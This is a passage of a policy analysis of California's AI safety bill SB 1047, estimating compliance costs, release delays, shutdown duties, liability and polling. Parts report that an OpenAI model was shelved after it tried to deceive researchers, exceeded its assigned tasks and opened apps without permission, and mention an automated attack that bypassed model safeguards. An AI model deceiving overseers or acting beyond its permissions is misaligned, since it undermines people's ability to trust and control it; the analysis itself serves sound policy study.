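| Peko Wan, chief executive of a payments company | Federal reporting rule | Personal estimate | $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company | Critic of the official figure |
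| Rinehart | Federal reporting rule | Answers from three AI models | 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year | Skeptical of official estimates |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Answers from leading AI models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Critic of the act |
| Assembly Committee on Appropriations | SB 53, July 2025 text | Department of Justice forecast | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year for eight staff | The department would receive the money |
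| Legislative Analyst's Office | Ballot measure on AI oversight | Official fiscal review | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by companies | Nonpartisan |

None of these figures is reliable. Rinehart called his "heroic" and noted that official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

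The estimate for New York's RAISE Act probably understates the burden of SB 1047, which also required a shutdown capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors, while RAISE covered only developers. An AI model can make a fair guess from a statute's text at how long documents and reviews will take, but it has much less to go on when estimating how long a company needs to test for biological weapons risks or to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

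Even so, the sums are small beside the cost of training. A study of privacy rules by California's economists, which Rinehart discusses, valued compliance work at an average of $56.40 an hour. Rinehart found contract software engineers who charged $395 an hour. Instead of using Rinehart's estimate of hours, the high case below assumes that a company hires 50 full-time specialists at $215,968 each, the average wage in Encina's research category.

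| Case | Calculation | Yearly cost | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,070 hours at $56.40 | $60,000 | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Middle | 2,810 hours at $395 | $1.1 million | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| High | 50 specialists at $215,968 | $10.8 million | 10.8% | 1.1% |

The high estimate leaves out employee benefits, audit fees and new security equipment, but it also assigns a full year of staff costs to one training run. A company that trained several large models a year would spread those costs across them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point about a stricter system that would require developers to justify the safety of their models to a regulator. Such rules cover few companies, and those companies can afford them.

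For the largest developers, time mattered far more than money, but the cost of compliance could have affected a company near the $100 million minimum. If crossing that threshold cost an extra $10 million a year, a startup planning a $105 million training run would have had a good reason to train a slightly smaller model. That would have slowed the startup a little, and the state would have learned nothing about its model.

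### Which duties could hold up a release

| Duty | When it applied | Likely effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan, cybersecurity, shutdown capability | Before training | Could delay the first covered run; later runs would reuse most of the work |
| Cloud provider's checks on a customer | When the customer used enough computing to train a covered model | Probably slight |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None on any particular release |
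| Statement of compliance | Up to 30 days after first use | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | None, apart from staff time |
| Assessment of critical harm, with test records | Before use or release | Could delay each major model |
| Safeguards and ways to trace harm to the model | Before use or release | Could delay each major model |
| Ban on use or release | While an unreasonable risk remained | A hold with no time limit |

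A company could not have begun training until it had met the bill's pre-training duties, but it could have written the required plan during the months it takes to secure chips and data for a large run. Security would have been harder to improve quickly. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January after the governor signs it, so developers would have had about three months to put reasonable protections in place before their next covered run. A company with weak security might have had to postpone that run, or argue that its protections were reasonable for a model with limited abilities.

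Audits could have seriously delayed releases under an earlier draft of the bill. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the June version would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before each release from 2028. The field hardly existed, so a shortage of accredited auditors could have held up finished models. The final August text required annual audits starting two years earlier but did not tie them to releases, so a late or critical audit would not by itself have stopped a launch.

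That leaves the assessment of whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company can do part of this during training by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The bill allowed this because its conditions for use did not apply to reasonable evaluation. But a checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model has, so the company would still have had to repeat the most important tests at the end. More staff can shorten some of these tests, but they help less with an experiment that follows volunteers over several weeks to see whether a model improves their laboratory skills.

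The bill would have delayed updates less than new models. It required a developer to assess the covered model but did not explicitly require a fresh assessment for each derivative. Under the California Legislature's final text, a derivative also needed no new statement of compliance if the developer had already filed one for the original. The ban on unreasonable risk still applied to derivatives, so a careful company would have tested any update that added much ability, but it could have reused a lot of its earlier work.

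Publishers of open-weight models would have needed the most time, because they would have had to consider what other people might do to a model after release. The committee supported the bill but worried about this. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behavior. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training, or one part in 65 million. The bill held the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that range. After the August change to reasonable care, developers would not have had to offer anything like a guarantee, but publishers of open-weight models would still have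 had many more possibilities to test than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### How long a hold could last

If the assessment had found an unreasonable risk, the hold would have lasted until the company reduced that risk. The company would not then have had to wait for a regulator.

The early drafts of SB 1047 could have caused much longer delays. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued in April that the certainty a developer needed for a safety determination was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". If that was right, a cautious company might never have finished its assessment. The final standard did not require certainty, so the objection is much weaker against it.

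Encina Advisors made a stronger version of this argument. In 2023, researchers built an automated attack that got past the safeguards of several open and closed models. A company that knew its model had dangerous abilities and that people could always get around the safeguards might have been unable to say that the remaining risk was reasonable. Whether it could would have depended on how it offered the model. Rinehart points out that leading companies now rely heavily on protections outside the model, such as content filters, human oversight and live monitoring. He meant this as a criticism of laws that regulate models, but SB 1047 let developers take safeguards into account when testing. A company that ran the model itself could therefore have ended some holds in days or weeks by improving a filter, without retraining the model. Published weights don't include these protections, so a company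 that wanted to publish them might have had to retrain the model or keep it on its own servers.

### What a shutdown capability involves

The bill did not specify how to build a full shutdown capability, and the work would have differed between training runs, models that serve customers, and copies that partners run.

Stopping a training run is relatively easy. The run is a single coordinated job on thousands of chips, and engineers already have to stop and restart it when equipment fails, using saved checkpoints so that they lose only the work done since the last one. To make this a dependable safety measure, a company would have had to decide who could give the order, make sure it reached every machine, and prevent anyone, including an AI agent with access to the cluster, from restarting the job. The main expense would have come from false alarms, not from maintaining the ability to stop.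 If a $100 million run lasts 100 days, each day of interruption delays the model and leaves about $1 million of computing idle.

A model that serves customers runs as many identical copies, often in several data centers. To shut it down, the company would have needed an up-to-date list of those copies, including versions fine-tuned for particular customers and forgotten test versions, and a way to stop them all and block new ones. Companies already withdraw faulty software in much the same way. Limiting the effect on customers would have taken more planning. SB 1047 required the developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, so a sensible company would have kept an older model ready to take over and practiced the switch.

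The shutdown requirement would have been hardest to meet for copies of a model run by partners. A cloud company may sell access to a developer's model from its own machines, and the developer may only be able to ask the company to stop those copies. The bill did not define "controlled", so to decide whether the developer controlled such copies, a court would probably have looked at the contract and at who could actually switch the machines off. A careful developer would have negotiated a right to demand an immediate stop and a technical means of enforcing it. New contracts could have included both with little extra work, but reopening existing ones might have taken months.

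A company does nearly all of this work once and then maintains it. The work could have delayed its first covered training run, because the shutdown capability had to exist before training began, but would have had little effect on later models.

### An estimate of the delay

The delay to a release can be written as

delay = extra testing time + (probability of a hold × length of the hold)

Extra testing time means only the days that testing adds between the end of training and release. The best recent evidence on how likely a hold is, and how long it lasts, comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved that model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz,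 *AI #195*). One of these five models was held back, or one of three if only the Astra models count. The replacement arrived between a few days and two months after the October date, and a month is a fair middle value.

The testing time is based on Rinehart's estimates of the hours the RAISE Act would require, assuming a team of ten working 40 hours a week. The middle case uses his lowest estimate and the high case his highest. Both assume that none of the work overlaps with training, which overstates the delay. But his hours may leave out a good deal of technical testing, which would understate it. The low case assumes that the company already runs adequate tests and that only one model in 20 is held back.

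| Case | Extra testing time | Probability of a hold | Length of the hold | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 days | 5% | 30 days | 1.5 days |
| Middle | 19 days | 20% | 30 days | 25 days |
| High | 49 days | 33% | 60 days | 69 days |

The probabilities are the weakest numbers here. They rest on one company's releases over three months, a period that attracts attention because a hold occurred. Some holds could also last much longer than others. If fixing a danger took six months, the high case would rise from 69 days to 109.

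These delays are averages, and no single release would have matched them. In the middle case, four models in five would have been released 19 days late and the fifth 49 days late. This uneven pattern is closer to how the bill would have worked than either side's description of it. The ban on dangerous releases could only have worked by delaying some of them, so Wiener was wrong that the bill would not impede innovation in any way. But the long delays would have fallen mostly on models that had given their developers a reason for concern.

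Such delays would have slowed AI progress as a whole only if work on each new generation of models had to wait for the last one to clear its tests. Suppose a company produces a new generation every three months, and each takes 25 days longer to reach the public. If work on the next generation continues in the meantime, users get each one 25 days late, but the pace of progress is the same. If the work has to wait, each generation takes about 116 days instead of 91, and progress is about a fifth slower.

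SB 1047 would have caused some of this second kind of delay, because a company could not have used a new model to write code for its successor until it had completed the assessment. This would probably have mattered little in 2024. It would matter more in 2026, when AI does a large share of the programming at the leading companies. But engineers could have kept working with the previous model, so the effect would have been well below a fifth.

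### How much the law would have added to what companies already did

The estimates above assume that companies would have done none of this work without SB 1047, but they did some of it anyway. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, though no law required it to. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some of its newest models.

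This change shows that months of testing are possible, and that a company under competitive pressure may give them up, as supporters of a binding rule had predicted. It also gives opponents an argument, because if a court had treated GPT-4's six months as the measure of reasonable care, SB 1047 would have delayed later models by far more than the high case allows. A court seems unlikely to have done so, because the bill told courts to compare a developer's plan with those of its competitors. If they all tested for two weeks, a company that did the same would have been in a fairly strong position. The law would then have done more to stop one company from falling below common practice than to lengthen everyone's tests.

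Holding back a model is a harder test of voluntary restraint, because it costs the company sales. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so withholding it was a sacrifice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

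SB 1047 might not have required this hold, because its ban applied only to an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model that lies to its testers and opens applications without permission is worrying, but it is unclear whether it poses a risk on that scale. The company's own standard may therefore have been stricter than the bill's, in which case the legal duty would have added no delay.

However, OpenAI's decision was not purely voluntary, because SB 53 had been in force since January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to review their precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company that ignored its published limits would have risked a penalty.

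SB 53 also provides some evidence about how much paperwork slows development. It requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and OpenAI still released three models in September alone. These reports evidently fit into a fast schedule, partly because the law accepts documents that companies already publish with their models. But SB 53 leaves out the parts of SB 1047 most likely to cause delay. It does not ban unreasonably risky releases, and the law firm ZwillGen lists safety procedures before training, yearly audits and full shutdown capability among the other omissions.

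If a company already did half of the extra testing in the middle case and would have imposed four out of five holds on its own, the law itself would have delayed it by about 11 days instead of 25. These fractions are guesses, but they show how much the delay depends on the company. A 2025 release from Senator Wiener's office said that "several" California developers had strong safety practices, which implies that others did not. The law would have slowed those others most. Mowshowitz thought that the law's main addition to existing law was transparency, which takes little time, and he was probably right about the most careful companies.

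## How far liability would have slowed releases

Companies can plan for the time that testing and paperwork take, but legal risk is harder to schedule. A company may meet every listed duty and still hold back a finished model if it cannot tell how a court will later view the decision to release it. Some of that risk existed without SB 1047, so the bill would have been responsible only for the increase.

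### What negligence law already covered

Tort law lets people sue for compensation for wrongful injuries. Dean Ball called it "an ambient legal phenomenon" in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* because it applies to software companies unless a statute exempts them. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Courts have not settled whether AI models are "products", which are subject to stricter rules.

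Suppose a company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and someone uses it to write a computer worm that wrecks a hospital's machines. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains what the hospital would have to prove:

- **Duty.** The company owed the hospital reasonable care. Courts usually accept this, because everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others.
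- **Breach.** The company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Following industry practice helps its defense but does not settle the matter, since a whole industry can be careless.
- **Causation.** The damage would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and was foreseeable enough to hold the company responsible.
- **Injury.** The hospital suffered actual harm, normally to people or property.

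Causation is the hardest element to prove because a criminal also helped cause the harm. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have made that defense difficult by warning publicly about misuse. Even so, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and judges could do the same for AI developers.

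Plaintiffs have since begun to test these rules in court. Ramakrishnan lists nine suits filed against OpenAI in California between August and December 2025, most over harm to its chatbot's users. OpenAI still released three frontier models in September 2026, so ordinary liability had not visibly slowed it. But these suits concern injuries to individuals, and a catastrophe would involve far larger sums.

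### What the bill would have added

Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, because no one was injured. SB 1047 would have given AI something closer to a traffic code. Developers would have had duties before training a model and before releasing it, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce them before anyone was harmed.

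For critical harms, the bill also addressed whether developers are responsible for misuse, a question that troubles courts. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against "materially enabling" a harm as well as causing one, so they could not have told the attorney general that misuse was entirely the criminal's responsibility. They would also have had to make harms traceable to their models, which would have helped with proof, since victims may never learn that AI was involved.

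Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, but it might also have helped victims in their own lawsuits. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, van der Merwe and colleagues write, and the bill would have preserved victims' existing rights and remedies. A hospital suing a developer could therefore have cited a skipped test. This qualifies Wiener's claim that the bill's liability was much smaller than what developers already faced. The bill's remedies may have been narrower, but they would have added to ordinary claims and could have strengthened them.

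The attorney general could also have sought punitive damages and legal fees. The bill's rule against shifting liability by contract would have mattered mainly to business customers, because a developer could otherwise have required them to pay its penalties.

### Would an uncertain standard have made companies wait?

Those who argue that liability would have slowed releases worry that nobody knows in advance what counts as reasonable, that a court judges the decision to release after something has gone wrong, and that the court compares the company with its rivals.

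Choi's article supports the first worry, although he thought the bill was a step in the right direction. He writes that "reasonable care" works well where people share norms and poorly where they disagree, and that decades of effort have produced no agreed definition of reasonable software development. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. By the 1980s, Ball writes, this uncertainty had left makers of vaccines and airplanes struggling to get insurance. He proposed that private bodies certify developers, who in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. SB 1047 offered no such protection, and even a developer with an excellent plan could have lost in court, because the factors for judging its care were "relevant but not conclusive".

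The bill's text gives less support to the worry about hindsight. All four factors for judging care concerned the developer's conduct, not the severity of the outcome. A jury that knows an attack succeeded may still overestimate how predictable it was, but this problem exists in every negligence case. The records the bill required might have reduced it by showing what the developer knew at release.

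Courts already treat industry custom as evidence, so comparing a company with its rivals would not have been new. But because every plan would have been public, a company might have delayed a release after seeing that a rival had adopted a longer testing period. The comparison would have given the least guidance to the first company to build a model with a new level of ability, which needed guidance most, because no "comparably powerful" model would have existed.

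The opposing view is that the bill mainly rewarded companies for taking care and keeping a record of it. Under ordinary negligence law, a company has a reason not to look for dangers, because its own test results may later help a plaintiff. For this reason, Ramakrishnan calls relying on lawsuits alone "in certain respects perverse." SB 1047 required the tests and counted rigorous investigation in the developer's favor. Even Ball, who opposed the bill, told Lawfare that publishing safety plans would have helped clarify what reasonable care meant.

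Documentation would have protected only companies that acted on it. A memo showing that a model could help build a weapon would have been highly damaging evidence against a developer that then released the model without safeguards. The need to add safeguards first could have delayed a release, as the bill intended.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that an earlier draft of the bill would lead labs to focus on checking boxes instead of making their systems safe, and that labs should pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Such strict liability would probably have slowed releases more than SB 1047. Ramakrishnan points out that a model can bring significant benefits to people other than its developer, and that a developer that had to pay for every misuse would have a reason to withhold useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

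### The expected legal cost of one release

A calculation shows when these risks would have been large enough to matter. Take the imaginary company from earlier, whose model cost $200 million in computing, and suppose it has no earlier violations. The cost that SB 1047 adds to a release is

added cost = p × [(b − a) × D + b × F]

where *p* is the chance that the release leads to a critical harm, *a* is the chance that the company then has to pay under existing law, *b* is the same chance under SB 1047, *D* is the damages and *F* is the maximum fine of $20 million. The first row assumes that *p* is 1 in 10,000, *a* is 20 percent, *b* is 30 percent and *D* is $500 million, the bill's threshold for some kinds of critical harm. All of these except the fine are assumptions, and each later row changes only what it names.

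| Assumption changed | Expected cost under existing law | Added by SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $5,600 |
| Fine three times as large | $10,000 | $6,800 |
| Chance of paying under SB 1047 is 60% | $10,000 | $21,200 |
| Damages of $10 billion | $200,000 | $100,600 |
| Chance of critical harm is 1 in 100 | $1 million | $560,000 |
| Both of the last two | $20 million | $10.1 million |

The chance of critical harm affects the added cost most, because serious people's estimates of it differ by factors of a hundred or more. The size of the fine hardly matters. The vagueness of the legal standard also matters little on its own, because even certain defeat in court would raise the added cost in the first row only to $42,000.

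If the new model brings in $1 million of profit a day, $5,600 is about eight minutes of profit, and no sensible company would delay a launch to avoid it. In the last row, suppose further testing would halve the chance of harm. Existing law alone would justify delaying the launch by up to ten days for that testing, and SB 1047 would add about five more. Liability would therefore have slowed a company substantially only if the company itself thought its model was quite dangerous.

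The calculation leaves out court orders, which might have mattered more. If there were a 1 percent chance that a judge would halt sales for 60 days over a violation that had harmed nobody, the expected loss would be $600,000, over a hundred times the added cost in the first row. But the company could have reduced that risk mainly by following its own published plan, which would have taken little extra time if the plan was realistic.

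Liability adds no further deterrence once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company. If the company in the example is worth $10 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe costs it no more than the case in the last row. For harms that large, any further deterrence would have had to come from the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. A cautious board or a nervous insurer might react more strongly than these averages suggest, especially at a smaller company.

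### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from negligence law. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares the belief that it does to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. Open release also removes the developer's usual ways of limiting harm, such as watching for suspicious use, blocking accounts and correcting faults. Ramakrishnan writes that publishing the weights irreversibly gives the world every ability that someone might draw out of the model.

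SB 1047 would have made the original developer answerable for most modified copies of its model. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, someone could have spent almost $30 million fine-tuning an open model before becoming its new developer. To hold the original developer liable for what a modified copy did, the attorney general would still have had to show a violation, such as failing to test how easily people could remove the safeguards.

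The bill would, however, have weakened the publisher's best defense, that the harm was unforeseeable. Choi thinks this defense is stronger when other people have retrained the model and the result behaves very differently. Under SB 1047, the safety plan would have had to describe how the tests dealt with such changes, and a company cannot easily call a danger unforeseeable after writing about it. Even expensive fine-tuning might not have ended the publisher's responsibility, because its plan also had to consider whether people could use the model to create another covered model that might cause critical harm.

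Later proposals divide responsibility between developers and those who modify their models differently. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability (2026) defines a "substantial alteration" as one that changes an AI model in ways its developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that directly causes the harm. That test tracks danger more closely than a spending threshold does, but its outcome is uncertain until a court rules. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing duties on the modifiers, such as testing for new dangerous abilities. SB 1047's $10 million minimum spared hobbyists and startups such duties but left the model's publisher to anticipate what they might do.

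Two other parts of the bill would have limited the publisher's exposure. One was the phrase "materially enabled." If it meant that the harm would not have happened without the model, the publisher would have had a good defense whenever an attacker could have caused the same harm with another open model. That defense would have grown stronger as rival models improved. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a June post from the research lab Answer.AI, already rated two Chinese open models as generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70B.

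The exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere was narrower. Other covered models did not count as sources, so a publisher could not have relied on the exclusion merely because a competitor's covered model gave the same answer. It could still have argued that its own model made no difference. *My takes on SB 1047*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the "ordinary person" of tort law knows things like ice making roads slippery, so much public technical knowledge might have fallen outside the exclusion. The exclusion also covered only information, so it would not have helped if a model had carried out a cyberattack itself.

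The shutdown duty did not add to this risk, because it did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Covering them would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights, since a publisher cannot switch those copies off. But this exemption would have made the decision to publish more important. A judge could have ordered a company to stop distributing a dangerous model, but not to retrieve the copies, so a court assessing whether the release was reasonable could have counted its permanence against the company.

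Under the final text, a company could have published a covered model if its tests, including tests with the safeguards removed, showed that the model added little to what attackers could already do. If the tests showed that the model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the ban on unreasonable risk would probably have prevented the company from releasing the weights. The Answer.AI post's claim that a law of this kind would completely block open development of large models, if it ever covered them, is therefore too strong for the final text.

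Between these cases, a careful publisher might have offered the model through its own servers first, watched how people tried to misuse it, and released the weights later. Ramakrishnan describes such staged releases as a way to reduce misuse. Staging could have delayed the weights by months, much longer than fines or damages would have delayed a release by a company that kept its model on its own servers.

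## Public opinion and support among AI lab employees

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least eight times between May and September 2024, though few Californians followed the argument over negligence law and open-weight models. A clear majority supported the bill in seven of those polls, and the bill's opponents paid for the other one. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also asked Newsom to sign the bill.

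### Eight polls and who paid for them

David Binder Research interviewed likely voters by phone and online in May for *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the survey, according to The American Prospect. Seventy-seven percent of respondents supported the bill, and two-thirds did not trust technology companies to give enough attention to safety.

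The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that argues for policies against catastrophic AI risk, ran three polls over the summer. It published the first two as *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, and The American Prospect reported the third. Support for the bill went from 59 percent to 65 and then 70, though the first rise is within the two polls' combined margin of error of about seven points.

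The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned the only poll from the bill's opponents. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

In September, Economic Security Project Action, which described itself as a co-sponsor, paid for a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The group's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), also cited a survey by the Latino Community Foundation, which the sponsors later listed as a supporter of the bill. For the last poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill.

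| Dates in 2024 | Pollster | Client | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% | Not published |
| 9 July | AIPI | Itself | 1,000 California voters | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | Itself | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
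| Late August | AIPI | Itself | California voters | Not reported | 70% | Not reported |
| By mid-September | Not named | Latino Community Foundation | Latino voters in California | Not reported | 75% | Not reported |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered US voters | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

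None of these clients was neutral about regulating AI. The independent surveys at the time asked about AI more generally. KQED reported a Pew Research Center finding that 67 percent of Americans who knew of chatbots such as ChatGPT worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Carnegie California (2025) had surveyed Californians about AI in 2023 and 2024, but in the context of global affairs. It published its first broad statewide survey on AI a year after the veto.

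### How the wording moved the answer

The two most distant results among California voters came from questions that hardly seem to describe the same bill.

| | David Binder Research, May | Bold Decision, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the law would do | Make companies "test for safety risks before releasing them" | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Whom it would affect | Developers of "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "small startup companies" |
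| What could go wrong | "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons" | Companies leaving, "taking investment and jobs away from California" |
| Penalty | Companies "held accountable by the Attorney General" | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" |
| Support | 77% | 28% |

Just before asking about the bill, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The state had about 18 million payroll jobs.

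Support for SB 1047 differed by 37 points between AIPI's second poll and Rosenblatt's, and most of that gap must have come from how the polls described the bill. A change in public opinion can't explain it, because AIPI finished polling on 5 August and Rosenblatt began on 9 August, before that month's amendments. Some of the gap came from the answer choices, since Rosenblatt offered "neutral" and a quarter of respondents chose it.

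Wiener called the Chamber's question the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, meaning one written to change opinions instead of measuring them. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. She had a point about the agency, since the July text did create a Frontier Model Division, and a very expensive model could have led to a fine of tens of millions of dollars. But the $100 million minimum excluded small startups, and no official could have told a company how to develop its model.

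Binder's description was closer to the bill's core, but it was one-sided. Respondents heard about testing, safeguards and disaster but not about audits, costs or objections, and the firm did not name the bill. Four months later, YouGov used almost the same description with a different population and got almost the same result. The two polls show how reliably a favorable summary produces support, but they are little evidence of how people would have weighed the other side's case.

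The AIPI poll with Ball is the best evidence of public opinion on the bill. In the first question, pollsters told voters that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, and would set up a new state board. They then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent of voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

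Colson and Ball then asked about the two sides' cases in more detail. After hearing the opponents' argument that the law should address current harms and leave long-term risks to Washington, voters still preferred the supporters' case by 54 percent to 28. When the question named people on each side, including Nancy Pelosi against the bill and Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for it, the result was 48 percent to 33. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then 15 as voters heard more from the opponents. A long campaign with enough advertising might have narrowed it further.

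Answers about federal and state power also depended on the options offered. Rosenblatt found that voters preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 percent to 25. When Colson and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress did nothing, 47 percent said yes and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Neither poll offered regulation by both levels of government, which many people probably wanted. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 73 percent of voters in a national poll the following May wanted both to regulate AI.

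### What voters knew

In polls that gave Californians a balanced account of SB 1047, around six in ten supported the bill and about a quarter opposed it. Support crossed party lines but was weaker among Republicans. In July, 44 percent of them supported the bill and 33 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024).

After the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "77% of California voters" among its supporters. That figure came from Binder's May poll, in which respondents reacted to an unnamed proposal before legislators rewrote much of the bill.

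AIPI also read too much into its polling. It reported in August that 69 percent of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 51 percent opposed letting companies redact their safety plans. AIPI concluded that the public had rejected Anthropic's amendments, but probably few respondents had a view on the Frontier Model Division before the poll.

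None of the published results shows how many people had heard of SB 1047. Rosenblatt asked how much respondents had heard about AI, not about the bill, and 87 percent answered "a lot" or "some". The best clue is AIPI's July poll, which let respondents decline to choose. In it, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14 percent wanted a veto, and about a third picked neither. YouGov offered only "sign it" and "reject it", and 80 percent chose to sign, the figure its client put in the headline.

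### The employees' letter

On 9 September 2024, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. Axios reported about 120 signers, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. Thirty-seven of them worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest included former employees of those companies and people at Anthropic and xAI. Some signers withheld their names. Those who gave them included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI.

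The signers argued that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons and to attack infrastructure. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The second claim was more useful to Wiener because it addressed the objection that the science of testing was not ready, and people who built and tested these models were well placed to judge that.

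This letter is separate from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. Its signers asked AI companies to commit to principles of openness so that employees could speak about risks, and did not ask the governor to sign anything. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have turned part of that request into law, which explains why supporters liked to cite the June letter.

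OpenAI's 15 signers in September were at most about 1.5 percent of its staff, which numbered well over 1,000 at the time. Google DeepMind had at least 2,000 employees, so its 19 signers were less than 1 percent. The sponsors later described the whole list as "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" and left out the word "former".

The 98 or 99 percent of employees who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily disagree with it. Signing meant publicly contradicting an employer, and OpenAI had until recently required departing staff to agree not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested equity, according to Vox reporting cited by Tech.co. But people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to sign such a letter, so although it shows that informed people inside the companies considered the bill workable, it can't show what a typical engineer thought.

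AIPI's polls do not show what AI lab employees thought of the bill. AIPI reported in July that 64 percent of respondents who worked in technology supported it and 17 percent opposed it, but many technology workers have nothing to do with frontier models. If technology workers made up a tenth of the sample, the figures also came from about 100 people, with a margin of error of at least ten points.

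### Why majority support did not decide the matter

The blog Astral Codex Ten later named "The Average Californian" as the bill's most important supporter, but few Californians acted on their support. According to the sponsors, over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition. If 62 percent of the state's roughly 22 million registered voters favored the bill, about one supporter in 3,400 called.

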